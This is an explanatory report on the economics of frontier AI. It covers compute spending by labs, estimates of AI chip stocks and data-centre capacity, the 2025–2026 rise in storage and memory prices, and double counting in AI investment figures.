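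The shares measure spending. The final runs probably account for a larger share of the operations performed, because chips sit idle more often during experiments while engineers debug code or restart failed jobs.

A 10% share implies that OpenAI spent ten times as much on research compute as on final runs, far above the factor of 2.2 that Cottier and colleagues used. The two figures aren't quite comparable, because a company's research budget also covers abandoned ideas and future models. But multiplying the cost of a final run by two or three will greatly understate what a frontier developer spends to stay competitive.

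### Research, inference and staff

Epoch AI has also broken down total expenses at three companies.

| | Anthropic, 2025 | MiniMax, January to September 2025 | Z.ai, January to June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total expenses | $9.7 billion | $314 million | $312 million |
| Research and training compute | 42% | 45% | 59% |
| Inference compute | 28% | 12% | 3% |
| Staff | 30%, including other costs | 15% | 23% |
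| Other | | 27% | 15% |

Compute accounted for more than half of spending at Anthropic, MiniMax and Z.ai. Anthropic spent a much larger share on inference because it had far more paid use, with $4.5 billion of revenue against $53 million at MiniMax and $27 million at Z.ai. The figures for the two Chinese companies come from published accounts, while Anthropic's come from press reports of its projections in December 2025. Epoch AI derived Anthropic's inference figure from a reported gross margin of 40%, treating the other 60% of revenue as inference cost.

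Staff make up a smaller share of costs at MiniMax and Z.ai than in the four model projects, where the share is 29% to 49%. This is partly because both companies rent most of their compute, and renting costs about twice as much as the first method assumes. If staff make up 40% of a project's cost, doubling the other 60% reduces their share to 25%.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI spend on compute

Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts Anthropic's compute spending at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, an annual rate of almost $40 billion. That quarter's spending would pay for about 20 final training runs the size of Grok 4's, based on Epoch AI's estimate of what that run cost.

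Some figures on this spending now come from Anthropic. On 26 October, it filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which a company needs to sell shares to the public in the United States. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) takes its headline figure, which covers the first half of 2026, from the filing. The article also confirms earlier press reports that put the spending at about $3 billion in the first quarter and $6 billion in the second.

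OpenAI spent about $16 billion on compute in 2025, and its president, Greg Brockman, testified that it would spend $50 billion in 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). That would roughly triple its spending. Research made up about 74% of OpenAI's compute spending in 2024, but the $9 billion projected for 2025 would be 56%. Total spending is therefore growing faster than the money available for training.

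Comparisons between OpenAI and Anthropic need an adjustment because both also sell their models through partners' clouds, such as Amazon's and Microsoft's. According to Epoch AI's documentation, Anthropic pays for the computing behind those sales, while OpenAI did not before 2026. Counting Microsoft's use of OpenAI's models might raise OpenAI's compute for 2025 by around 25%.

The identity converts growth in spending into growth in compute only if the price of compute is known. Epoch AI reported in May 2026 that the rental price of a GPU-hour had risen by about 30% so far that year. At that price, tripling a budget buys only about 2.3 times as many hours on the same chips. Newer chips and long contracts at older prices reduce the effect, but Anthropic has been buying at short notice. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, puts its short-term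 purchases in the third quarter at $5 billion, about half of its compute spending. Anthropic has also signed compute commitments of $895.4 billion for later years.

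## Counting the world's AI chips and data centres

By the end of 2025, chip makers had sold AI chips with the computing power of about 20 million H100s, more than half of it in that year. Perhaps only 12 to 16 million H100-equivalents were running, because chips take months to install. Chip makers rarely say how many chips they sell, so analysts estimate sales from revenue and prices, then check the estimates against company statements and satellite images of data centres.

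### From revenue to chips

Nvidia's chips make up over 60% of the total, and its accounts are the most informative. Each quarter it reports its revenue from "compute", which is mostly AI chips and servers. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, analysts subtract a few percent for software and cloud services, then split the rest among chip models using Nvidia's comments to investors. They divide each model's revenue by its estimated price to get the number of chips, and convert that number to H100-equivalents.

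The table shows the calculation for Nvidia in the third quarter of 2025, using Epoch AI's estimates from January 2026. Nvidia doesn't publish revenue for each type of chip, so the revenue column shows the estimated number of chips multiplied by their average price.

| Chip | Revenue | Price | Chips | H100-equivalents per chip | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B300 | $23.3 billion | $43,000 | 541,000 | 2.53 | 1.37 million |
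| B200 | $12.8 billion | $37,000 | 347,000 | 2.53 | 0.88 million |
| H100 and H200 | $3.2 billion | $25,000 | 127,000 | 1 | 0.13 million |
| H20 | $0.2 billion | $12,000 | 17,000 | 0.15 | Under 0.01 million |
| Total | $39.5 billion | | 1,032,000 | | 2.37 million |

The total revenue is plausible because Nvidia reported $111 billion of compute revenue for the nine months to October 2025, an average of $37 billion a quarter, and sales were rising. Prices are less certain. Estimates for a B200 range from $30,000 for the chip alone to $49,000 for its share of a full rack, which includes network equipment that Nvidia reports separately. Epoch AI uses a range of $33,000 to $42,000, and at those prices $12.8 billion would buy between 306,000 and 389,000 chips.

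Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, provided a rare check on these estimates. He said that by October 2025 the company had shipped 4 million H100s and H200s and 3 million Blackwell chips outside China. Epoch AI's model gives 4.3 million and 2.5 million. If Huang's figures are exact, the model is too low by about 0.9 million H100-equivalents, or roughly 5% of all the AI computing power sold by then. (Huang actually said 6 million Blackwells, because he counts each one as two.)

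### Other chip makers

The estimate for Google's TPUs starts from the accounts of their supplier, Broadcom. Broadcom's AI revenue was about $20 billion in 2025. Around 65% of it came from custom chips, and Google bought perhaps 90% of those, so Google spent about $12 billion. Epoch AI estimates the price of a TPU by adding Broadcom's profit to the cost of the silicon, memory and packaging. A TPU v7 costs about $5,000 to make. If Broadcom keeps 60% of the selling price, the price is $5,000 / 0.4, or $12,500.

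The mix of old and new chips can affect estimates of total computing power more than the number of chips does. According to Epoch AI's *Changelog*, a January 2026 revision assumed that Google switches to new TPUs faster than previously thought. The revision raised the estimated number of TPUs by 5% and their estimated computing power by 36%.

Epoch AI used satellite images and company statements to estimate how many of Amazon's Trainium2 chips were at two data centres built for Anthropic. It then guessed what share of all Trainium2s those sites held, which gave a total of about 2.5 million. In February 2026, Amazon said it had 1.4 million, and Epoch AI lowered its figure to match. The estimate of around a million chips at the two sites may have been about right, but the assumed share was too low.

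Estimates of Huawei's AI chip production come from outside analysts and vary widely. The US Commerce Department put 2025 production at 200,000 chips, while the research firm SemiAnalysis estimated about 800,000. Epoch AI uses a figure close to the higher one, because SemiAnalysis gave much more detail and the Commerce Department's figure may cover only chips made entirely in China. Cambricon, a smaller Chinese maker, publishes its unit sales. After subtracting cheap chips for small devices, Epoch AI counts 110,000 Cambricon AI chips in 2025, each about a quarter as fast as an H100.

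The database leaves out Meta's and Microsoft's own chips, Intel's Gaudi, and chips from start-ups such as Cerebras and Groq. Epoch AI thinks these together make up less than 10% of global AI computing power, though it has researched most of them only lightly. The database also excludes gaming cards, which some researchers use for AI. Its records begin in 2022 for Nvidia and Google and in 2024 for most other makers.

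### Sold and running

Epoch AI counts chips when they are ready for delivery or installation, not when a data centre turns them on, but sales data can still give a rough estimate of how many are running. The quarterly estimates, with Trainium2 reduced to 1.4 million chips, add up to 12.2 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of June 2025 and 16.0 million by the end of September. If installation takes three to six months, roughly 12.2 to 16.0 million H100-equivalents were running at the end of December.

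The lower figure of three months matches the time Epoch AI allows for installing servers in a finished building at one Huawei site. The upper figure is an assumption that allows for chips having to wait for a building or a power connection. With these lags, between 20% and 40% of all the computing power sold since 2022 was not yet in use. The share is large because sales were growing so fast that the last few months' deliveries made up much of the total.

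Retirements matter much less. The chips in the database sold before 2024 add up to only 1.6 million H100-equivalents, so even if owners had scrapped all of them, the total would fall by 8%.

### Why published growth rates differ

Epoch AI has published several growth rates for AI computing power. They differ mostly because they cover different periods, count either total capacity (stock) or newly added capacity (flow), and measure capacity in different ways.

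| Growth per year | Period | Quantity | Stock or flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.3× (90% interval 2.7× to 4.1×) | 2022 to 2025 | 8-bit computing power of chips sold each quarter | Flow |
| 2.5× | Since 2024 | The same | Flow |
| About 3× | End of 2024 to end of 2025 | 8-bit computing power of all chips sold to date | Stock |
| 2.6× | Year to mid-2026 | The same | Stock |
| 4.6× | Year to mid-2026 | Capacity of all chips sold to date to run AI agents | Stock |

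Epoch AI describes the 3.3× rate it published in January 2026 as growth in total available capacity, but it fitted the trend to quarterly sales. The rate therefore measures growth in sales, as does the 2.5× rate published in October, but over a longer period that includes the surge of 2023. In Epoch AI's quarterly data, the computing power of Nvidia's sales grew 5.8× in the year to the fourth quarter of 2023 and 2.8× in the following year.

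The addition of more chipmakers to the data in 2024 could also have inflated the January rate. Epoch AI says these makers accounted for less than 10% of chip production at the time, but in its own table they supply about a quarter of the computing power sold in the first quarter of that year. The effect is probably small, because Nvidia's sales, which the data cover throughout, grew about 3.2× a year from the third quarter of 2022 to the third quarter of 2025.

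Growth may have slowed further since 2024, but Epoch AI found that the slowdown was not statistically significant. It may only be a lull between chip generations, because Nvidia had recorded no sales of its new Rubin chips by the end of July 2026.

The stock of AI chips grew from 6.7 million to about 20 million H100-equivalents in 2025, a faster rate of growth than that of sales. By mid-2026 its growth had slowed to 2.6× a year, close to the growth rate of sales.

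The 4.6× rate is higher because it uses the Inference Performance Index, which, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, measures more than arithmetic speed. The average H100-equivalent became about 1.8 times as good at running agents within a year (4.6 ÷ 2.6). The 4.6× rate is useful for estimating how much work AI agents can do, but it would overstate growth in the FLOP available for training.

### AI supercomputers since 2019

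Chip sales data go back only to 2022 and don't show how many chips work together. In *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), Konstantin Pilz and colleagues collected data on 500 large AI computing systems from 2019 to 2025. They estimated that these systems had 10% to 20% of the computing power of all such systems in March 2025.

The speed of the leading systems grew 2.5× a year, while their hardware cost grew 1.9× a year, doubling every 13 months, and their power needs doubled about every year. Speed per dollar therefore grew about 1.3× a year, and speed per watt about 1.25×. Most of the growth in speed came from owners spending more money and using more electricity.

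Companies owned 40% of the computing power in the dataset in 2019 and more than 80% in 2025, while the shares owned by governments and universities fell. The change is too large to be due only to sampling, but the exact shares are uncertain because the dataset covers only systems with enough public information. For this reason, the Federal Reserve (2026), which uses Epoch AI's data on computing clusters, treats the figures for China as lower bounds.

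### Measuring data centres from above

Epoch AI now also tracks individual data centres. It finds them through company announcements, news and satellite images, then uses images, permits and company statements to estimate their power, computing capacity and cost, according to its *Methodology*. It counts buildings as one data centre if they are close together, usually within 10 kilometres, and share an operator or hardware owner. The buildings don't have to be connected by a network, so a large data centre isn't necessarily one large computer.

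Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, shows how the method works. In *Huawei Horinger*, Epoch AI judged that the first building was operating in June 2025 because it looked complete and the cooling fans had left coloured traces in the image, a sign that they were spinning. In March 2026, another building had cooling towers, but a crane still stood over it and no water vapour was visible, so Epoch AI didn't count it. By May, its fans were turning and cars were parked outside. After a third building opened in August, the estimate reached 81,000 H100-equivalents and 170 megawatts.

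Images can't show which chips are inside a data centre or how many racks are full, so Epoch AI relies on company statements, chip supply and reported occupancy. The resulting estimates can change noticeably. *AI data centers updates* lists a November 2026 revision that lowered Horinger's computing power from 89,000 to 81,000 H100-equivalents and its estimated cost from $7.0 billion to $6.4 billion.

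The first version of the database covered 13 large American sites, which held about 15% of the AI computing power delivered worldwide. By September 2026 it covered 86 sites and 44% of that power, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. More than half of the computing power in the sales estimates therefore has no known location, so site data can't yet confirm the global total.

### The largest sites

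Which data centre is largest depends on the measure. In November 2026, the site Amazon built for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, had the most power for computing equipment, at about 1,037 megawatts. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* ranks SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 second, at 946 megawatts, and OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, third, at 824 megawatts.

Colossus 2 has the most computing power, with about 1.11 million H100-equivalents. New Carlisle should have had about 820,000 by late June, according to Epoch AI's timeline. It mainly uses Trainium2 chips, which perform fewer operations per watt than the Blackwells in Colossus 2. Elon Musk's count of 550,000 Blackwells at Colossus 2 would be 1.39 million H100-equivalents, a quarter more than Epoch AI's estimate. His figure may include chips that had arrived but weren't yet running.

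Cottier (2026), in *The record for computing capacity in a single data center has doubled*, finds that this record has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or grown 3.3× a year. The record for electrical power doubled only every ten months, or grew 2.3× a year. More efficient chips account for the difference, about 1.4× a year. Computing capacity also grew faster than the 2.5× a year that Pilz and colleagues found, but Cottier's estimate covers a much shorter period and includes sites whose buildings may not work together.

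Several planned sites are much larger. Meta's Hyperion had no AI computing power in operation in April 2026, and Epoch AI expected none before December. Epoch projected that the site would reach 3.7 million H100-equivalents by January 2028, more than three times Colossus 2's current capacity. The projection depends on Meta keeping to its construction schedule.

### The cost of a gigawatt

Epoch AI puts the capital cost of Colossus 2 at $35.8 billion, including the buildings, chips and other equipment. Divided by its 0.946 gigawatts of power for computing equipment, that is about $38 billion per gigawatt.

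Horinger has the same ratio of cost to power, $38 billion per gigawatt, although it uses different chips and is in a different country. The ratio also stays the same in Epoch AI's projections for both sites. This suggests that Epoch AI calculates cost mainly from power, so the matching ratios are not independent evidence of the cost per gigawatt.

Chip prices provide a separate check on the estimated cost of Colossus 2. It has the computing power of about 440,000 Blackwells, which would cost $16 billion to $19 billion at the prices in the table above. That is about half of the estimate, and the other half would have to cover servers, networks, buildings and power equipment. Another Epoch AI estimate put New Carlisle at $35 billion for about 1.1 gigawatts, or $32 billion per gigawatt. A reasonable figure for a one-gigawatt centre is therefore $30 billion to $40 billion, though buyers with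 cheaper chips could pay less.

### Where the chips are

Customs records show which countries chips go to. The chips a country imports and makes, minus those it exports, should still be there. Epoch AI used customs and production data to estimate that 72% of the AI computing power sold since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips made in China. Pilz and colleagues used a different method and put the American share at about 75%.

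Customs records miss smuggled chips, but mismatches between two countries' records can suggest smuggling. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, the gap is consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips.

A broader estimate puts the total smuggled into China by the end of 2025 at between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents. The median, 660,000, would be about a third of all the AI computing power in China. This implies a Chinese total of about 2 million, or a tenth of what chip makers had sold worldwide. US export rules also generally allow Chinese companies to rent computing power abroad.

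Huawei has overtaken Nvidia as the main source of AI computing power in China, measured by chips' rated speed, after US restrictions interrupted Nvidia's exports. But Epoch AI expects Huawei's 2026 output, measured in computing power, to be less than 4% of Nvidia's.

The gap also appears at individual sites. Horinger has 7% of the computing power of Colossus 2 but 18% of its electrical power, so it needs about 2.5 times as much electricity per H100-equivalent. Epoch AI estimates that it also costs about 2.5 times as much, at $79,000 per H100-equivalent compared with $32,000. The cost comparison is weaker evidence, because Epoch AI appears to apply the same cost per gigawatt to both sites. If Huawei pays less than that for its chips and buildings, Horinger's cost disadvantage is smaller than its electricity disadvantage.

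## Tracking the price of data storage

The price of hard disk storage fell by about 14% a year from 2009 to 2022, judging by one large buyer's records, then rose about 2.5-fold in the year to August 2026. Flash storage prices rose even more, and new AI data centres caused much of the increase. A language model's training text still costs almost nothing to store, because it fits on two large disks. Video, saved copies of models and the data that models produce while running take up far more space.

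A hard disk drive stores bits as magnetized spots on spinning platters. A solid-state drive (SSD) stores them as electric charge in flash memory chips. It is faster than a hard disk but costs more per byte. Working memory, or DRAM, is faster still but loses its contents when the power goes off. A gigabyte is a billion bytes, a terabyte is 1,000 gigabytes, a petabyte is 1,000 terabytes, and an exabyte is 1,000 petabytes.

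### Two price series

John McCallum collected the lowest disk drive prices he could find, going back to 1956. Our World in Data's *Historical price of disk drives* (2024) uses his series up to 2023 and converts it to constant 2020 dollars per terabyte. McCallum also included some floppy drives that were not the cheapest per byte, because their low unit price made disk drives affordable to ordinary buyers. A trend fitted to the lowest prices should exclude these floppy drives.

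Backblaze, a cloud storage company, has records of what it paid for about 265,000 drives. In Backblaze's *Hard Drive Cost Per Gigabyte* (2022), the average price falls from $0.114 per gigabyte in January 2009 to $0.0144 in November 2022, 13.8 years later. The annual factor is

(0.0144 / 0.114)^(1/13.8) = 0.86

so the price fell about 14% a year. Each dollar bought about 1.16 times as much storage as the year before, a doubling time of 4.6 years. The computing speed that a dollar buys has recently doubled every 1.7 years.

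The price Backblaze paid for storage fell by about 1.2% a month. Backblaze gives the rate as 0.52%, because it divided the total fall of 87.4% by the number of months, which ignores compounding. At 0.52% a month, or about 6% a year, the price would have been 4.8 cents in late 2022, more than three times what Backblaze paid.

### What changes the rate

Backblaze's prices are not adjusted for inflation. US consumer prices rose about 40% over the same period, so Backblaze's prices fell about 16% a year after inflation. McCallum's inflation-adjusted series will therefore fall faster than Backblaze's even for identical drives.

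The choice of drive can matter more. On Amazon in 2017, Seagate's 4-terabyte consumer drive cost 2.5 cents per gigabyte, its 8-terabyte drive 3.8 cents and its 1-terabyte drive 5 cents. A series of lowest prices would include only the 4-terabyte drive. Backblaze also avoids drives that partly overlap their tracks to fit in more data. These are sometimes cheaper but slow to overwrite old data.

In 2022, Backblaze predicted that the ordinary retail price of hard drives would reach 1 cent per gigabyte in mid-2025. Whether it did depends on which drives are counted. Niall Douglas (2026) writes in *Niall’s virtual diary archives* that he paid about €300 before tax and delivery for a factory-refurbished 28-terabyte drive in 2025, or 1.1 euro cents per gigabyte. A new 30-terabyte drive for data centres cost $495 that summer, or 1.65 cents per gigabyte.

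List prices and purchase prices are usually close. Backblaze buys thousands of drives at a time on contracts that fix the price and delivery date. In 2022 it thought this might cost a dollar or two more per drive than a good retail offer, which was less than 1% of the price of a 16-terabyte drive. The gap can be much wider during a shortage, as it was in 2026.

### Why the decline slowed

Disk prices fell mainly because manufacturers packed bits closer together. Halving the area of each bit doubles a drive's capacity without adding parts. The Register (2014) cites a 50-million-fold increase in density over 41 years, which is a doubling every 19 months, or growth of 1.54× a year. If the price of a drive stays the same, that growth cuts the price per gigabyte by 35% a year.

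The expectation that density would keep growing at such a rate became known as Kryder's law, after Mark Kryder, a former chief technology officer of Seagate. Storage prices were consistent with this expectation until about 2010. David Rosenthal's *The Medium-Term Prospects for Long-Term Storage Systems* (2016) estimates that disk prices fell by 30% to 40% a year for about 30 years. Backblaze's records begin near the end of this period.

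| Period | Start (per gigabyte) | End (per gigabyte) | Fall per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2009 to January 2011 | $0.11 | $0.06 | 26% |
| January 2011 to January 2015 | $0.06 | $0.038 | 11% |
| January 2015 to January 2017 | $0.038 | $0.028 | 14% |
| January 2017 to November 2022 | $0.028 | $0.0144 | 11% |

The second period includes the 2011 floods in Thailand, where manufacturers made a large share of the world's disks. According to Rosenthal, the floods nearly halved supply and nearly doubled prices, which then fell slowly as factories recovered. Backblaze paid higher prices until mid-2013. The floods don't explain the longer slowdown, because it began in 2010 and continued after supply recovered.

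The main cause was a physical limit on how small the magnetic grains that store each bit can be. If the grains are too small, heat can flip their magnetization and erase the data. Manufacturers can use a material that holds its magnetization more firmly, but then the drive's write head is too weak to change it. Heat-assisted magnetic recording solves this by briefly heating each spot with a laser as the head writes to it.

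Heat-assisted drives took far longer to arrive than the industry expected. In 2008, Seagate's roadmap showed them replacing the existing kind of drive in 2009. In 2016, Seagate planned to ship them in 2017. By October 2026, two cloud companies were taking growing numbers of Seagate's 44-terabyte heat-assisted drives, and its rival Western Digital planned to start shipping its own in volume in early 2027.

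Meanwhile, manufacturers fitted more platters into the same case and filled drives with helium, which causes less drag than air. These changes raised capacity, but extra platters cost money, so the price per gigabyte fell more slowly than when most capacity gains came from storing data more densely.

The slowdown made a large difference over time. If Backblaze's price had fallen 30% a year from 2009, it would have paid about 0.08 cents per gigabyte in late 2022, one-eighteenth of the actual price. At 40% a year, it would have paid about 1/150 of the actual price. Rosenthal expected a wider gap, of 130 to 300 times by 2020, but his figures imply that prices would otherwise have halved every year, faster than the historical range he gives.

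### A forecast for 2020

In *After Hard Drives* (2009), Kryder and his student Chang Soo Kim compared hard disks with 13 newer storage technologies to see whether any could be cheaper per terabyte by 2020. They assumed that the new technologies would overcome their remaining problems, and they extended the existing trend for disks. According to *What Comes After Hard Drives?* (2009), an article on the study, a two-platter 2.5-inch drive would hold more than 14 terabytes in 2020 and cost about $40. The Register gives the capacity as more than 40 terabytes.

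The price forecast was far too low. A 14-terabyte drive for $40 would cost 0.29 cents per gigabyte. Backblaze's records imply that it was paying about 2 cents in 2020, seven times as much. Drives with 14 terabytes existed, but they were larger 3.5-inch models and cost about $280 each at Backblaze's prices. The 40-terabyte version of the forecast was wrong by a factor of 20.

The shortfall was visible by 2014. A typical drive held 500 gigabytes in 2009, so reaching 14 terabytes required growth of 35% a year. At that rate, a drive would have held 2.3 terabytes in 2014, but 2.5-inch drives with two platters held about 1 terabyte that year, or 500 gigabytes per platter.

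Kryder and Kim did better on their main question. None of the 13 alternatives displaced hard disks, which were still the cheapest of these technologies per terabyte in 2020. They expected flash to reach technical limits before 2020, but manufacturers got around those limits by stacking memory cells in layers and storing more bits in each cell. Flash cost nearly 10 times as much per gigabyte as disk in 2009 and about 6 times as much in spring 2025. It took over in phones and laptops, where speed and size matter, while most bulk storage in data centres remained on disks.

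### The reversal of 2025 and 2026

Prices for disks, flash and working memory then rose at the same time. Two of the rows below use a price index from Vdura, a storage software company, as reported in Notebookcheck's *Enterprise SSDs now cost 18.6× more than HDDs*. The other two come from multiplying together the market researcher TrendForce's estimates of quarterly changes in contract prices, which large buyers negotiate with manufacturers.

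| Product | Period | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 30-terabyte hard disk | Third quarter of 2025 to August 2026 | $495 to $1,216 (2.5×) |
| 30-terabyte data-centre SSD | Third quarter of 2025 to August 2026 | $3,460 to $22,600 (6.5×) |
| Flash memory, contract price | Fourth quarter of 2025 to fourth quarter of 2026 | 3.1× to 3.6× |
| Ordinary DRAM, contract price | Third quarter of 2025 to first quarter of 2026 | 2.8× to 2.9× |

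The last quarter in each TrendForce row is a forecast. I-Connect007's *Price Rally Drives 4Q25 DRAM Revenue Up 29.4%* reports that DRAM prices rose 45% to 50% in the fourth quarter of 2025, and TrendForce's *1Q26 Memory Price Outlook Sharply Upgraded as QoQ Increases Hit Record Highs* (2026) forecast a further rise of 90% to 95% in the first quarter of 2026. Previously, the largest quarterly rises had been around 35%, according to I-Connect007's *AI Architecture Evolution to Drive Memory Market to New Revenue Peak*.

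In August 2026, a gigabyte cost about 4 cents on a hard disk and 75 cents on an SSD. A gigabyte of DRAM cost about $30 in late November, based on the spot price of $60.33 for a 16-gigabit chip.

Vdura sells systems that combine disks with SSDs, so it benefits from showing that systems built only from SSDs are expensive. Its disk price is also higher than what the largest customers pay. 鲍 (2026) reports in *希捷电话会* that Seagate earned $4.23 billion and shipped 220 exabytes in the quarter to early October, 90% of it to data centres. That is about $19 per terabyte, less than half of Vdura's $41. According to 鲍's *西部数据电话会*, Western Digital's average price per terabyte rose 28% in a year, far less than Vdura's 2.5-fold increase. Large customers had signed long-term contracts at lower prices, while one analyst estimated that spot buyers were paying 30% to 40% more than Vdura's price.

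### AI's part in the increase

AI raises demand for storage and memory directly, and shortages of one product also raise demand for another. DRAMeXchange, a TrendForce service, found that cloud companies moved orders to SSDs partly because they couldn't get enough hard disks. TechNews' *AI 加持、通用型缺貨 HDD 價格連 5 季上漲、漲幅擴大* (2026) attributes five consecutive quarterly increases in disk contract prices to strong demand from Chinese PC makers and to disk manufacturers serving data centres first, which left too few drives for other buyers. For memory, TrendForce (2026) notes that high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the fast memory mounted next to AI chips, takes up silicon wafers that manufacturers could otherwise use for ordinary DRAM.

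Supply grew slowly because manufacturers expanded cautiously after years of unstable prices. TrendForce's *Memory Industry to Maintain Cautious CapEx in 2026* (2025) forecast that DRAM makers would raise investment by only 14% in 2026, to $61.3 billion, and spend much of it on better manufacturing processes and HBM. Western Digital and Seagate have refused to increase the number of drives they can make. Seagate instead plans to ship about 25% more capacity to data centres each year by storing data more densely on its drives.

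Higher production costs explain little of the rise in disk prices. Seagate's cost per terabyte was still falling in 2026, though more slowly than its earlier 15% a year because the components it buys had become more expensive. Its gross margin rose above 57%.

A small shortfall can raise prices a lot when buyers are determined to get supplies. TrendForce's *NAND Flash Supply Growth to Outpace Demand in 2027* (2026) estimates that flash supply was 4% to 5% below demand in 2026, yet contract prices more than tripled. Disk prices only doubled when the Thai floods removed nearly half of supply. The comparison is imperfect because the flash estimate measures demand at prices that had already driven many buyers away. For example, TrendForce expected phone makers to produce 15% to 20% fewer phones that year.

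The clearest evidence of AI's role in storage prices came in late 2026, when Chinese cloud companies cut their SSD orders for 2027 by more than American companies added, according to Evertiq's *NAND flash prices set to fall in 2027* (2026). The Chinese companies couldn't get enough GPUs, already had large stocks of storage, and faced fierce price competition in selling AI services. Spot prices for flash fell more than 20%, though weak sales of phones and PCs also contributed to the fall.

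Memory prices also affect how much computing power an AI budget buys. TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026) estimated that DRAM and flash would take up 47% of large cloud companies' capex in 2026 and 68% in 2027. Some of the growth in capex therefore pays for more expensive memory instead of more computers.

### How long the shortage may last

Flash will probably get cheaper first. TrendForce expects contract prices to fall by up to 5% in the first quarter of 2027, and prices of all flash products to be falling from the second quarter. It expects manufacturers to produce 25% to 30% more flash, measured in bits, in 2027 than in 2026.

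DRAM prices will take longer to fall, because American companies bought most of the supply that Chinese companies gave up. EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026) gives forecast price rises of 5% to 10% in the first quarter of 2027, 3% to 8% in the second, and 0% to 5% in each of the last two. DRAM would then be 8% to 31% more expensive at the end of 2027 than a year earlier. GeekRadar's *Why SSD flash could get cheaper a year before RAM does* (2026) reports that TrendForce expects the first broad fall in DRAM prices in early 2028, or in late 2027 if companies buy far fewer servers.

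Manufacturers expect the shortage to last even longer. 권 (2026) reports in *내년 메모리 시장 엇갈린 전망…낸드값 하락·D램 공급 부족* that Samsung expects memory to be scarce through 2028. SK hynix, another Korean memory maker, considers its DRAM and HBM effectively sold out until 2029, but that includes contracts it was still negotiating. Seagate has allocated most of its data-centre capacity through 2028. These companies benefit when customers expect scarcity and sign long contracts, but signed contracts are better evidence of a shortage than forecasts are.

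TrendForce's forecasts have changed quickly. In July 2026 it expected flash supply to ease in the second half of 2027, but by November it expected prices to fall from the start of that year. Its forecast for 2026 DRAM revenue rose from $404 billion early in the year to $619 billion in May, and its November figures imply about $680 billion. When prices fall depends on how much cloud companies buy, which could change just as quickly.

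### How much storage AI needs

The text for training a large language model takes up little space. Developers store each token as a number, and 4 bytes are enough for any vocabulary in use. For 15 trillion tokens, about as many as Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B, that is

(15 × 10¹²) × 4 bytes = 6 × 10¹³ bytes, or 60 terabytes

This much data fits on two 30-terabyte disks, which together cost $2,432 at Vdura's August 2026 price and $990 a year earlier. Training Llama 3.1 405B cost about $50 million, so the disks would add 0.005% to that at the 2026 price. Storing three copies on SSDs would cost about $136,000, or less than 0.3% of the training cost. Developers collect more raw text than they use, but even 100 times as much data would fit on 200 disks costing about $243,000.

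A working storage system costs more than its drives. Vdura estimates that a 25-petabyte system built only from SSDs would cost $51.6 million, although the drives alone would cost about $19 million at Vdura's prices. Servers, networking and spare capacity probably make up much of the difference. Vdura estimates that a system combining SSDs with hard disks would cost $12.9 million.

Video takes up much more space than text. An hour of high-definition video, compressed to a typical rate of 5 megabits per second, takes up 2.25 gigabytes. A million hours take up 2.25 petabytes, 37 times as much as the training text above, and would need 75 disks. Companies developing robots and self-driving cars record video continuously from many cameras, and Western Digital reports growing demand from such customers in Asia.

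During training, developers also save the state of the model at intervals, so they don't have to start again after a hardware failure. They often save about 14 bytes per parameter, because resuming requires both the parameters and running averages of past changes. For Llama 3.1 405B, that is 5.7 terabytes per save. Hourly saves over 78 days would take up nearly 11 petabytes if developers kept them all, but they usually delete most of them.

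Speed is a bigger problem than capacity here, because the chips may have to wait while the system saves the model. A single hard disk writes about 250 megabytes a second, so one save would take more than six hours. A fast SSD could do it in about six minutes, and many drives in parallel take much less. This is one reason AI data centres buy flash even when disks cost far less per byte.

Running AI models also produces data, such as conversations and records of what AI agents did. Seagate's chief executive, Dave Mosley, expects billions of agents to perform hundreds of billions of operations a day within ten years, and predicts that this will increase demand for disks. Text records alone would add little to that demand. If agents performed 500 billion operations a day and each operation left 10 kilobytes of text, they would produce about 1.8 exabytes a year, or 0.2% of what Seagate now ships.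 If each operation left a megabyte, as an image might, the total would be about a fifth of Seagate's shipments.

Stored context, known as the key-value cache, takes up the most space per token. As a language model reads a text, it calculates numbers for each token and uses them whenever it produces a new token. Storing these numbers means the model does not have to process the whole text again. For Llama 3.1 405B with 16-bit numbers, they take up about 0.5 megabytes per token, roughly 130,000 times as much as the token itself. A 100,000-token conversation therefore requires about 52 gigabytes of stored context for 0.4 megabytes of text.

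That much DRAM would have cost about $1,500 in November 2026, while the same capacity on an SSD cost about $39 at August prices. Operators therefore move context from memory to flash when they don't need it immediately. TrendForce's *NAND Flash Market Bulletin* (2025) lists this practice among the causes of rising SSD demand. Nvidia and Google have also developed ways to compress stored context, and many newer models store less per token. Companies could use these savings to buy less memory, or to serve more users and support longer conversations with the memory they have.

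## Adding up what companies invest

Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent $416 billion on capital expenditure (capex) in 2025, and investors put $345 billion into private AI companies. The sum, $761 billion, overstates what went into AI. Some of the capex was for other purposes, and AI companies spent much of the money they raised on renting computing capacity that the capex had paid for.

### One dollar counted several times

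"AI investment" can mean capex, funding rounds (in which a private company sells new shares to investors), acquisitions, or what AI developers pay for cloud computing. The same money often passes through several of these. For example, an investor might put a dollar into an AI developer that spends 70 cents of it on compute (compute made up 70% of Anthropic's expenses in 2025). If the cloud company uses 50 of those cents to build a data centre, the chip maker gets about 25 cents.

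| Payment | Amount | Reported as |
|---|---|---|
| Investor to AI developer | $1.00 | Private funding |
| AI developer to cloud company | $0.70 | Compute spending |
| Cloud company to its suppliers | $0.50 | Capex |
| Part of this that goes to the chip maker | $0.25 | Chip revenue |
| Sum | $2.45 | |

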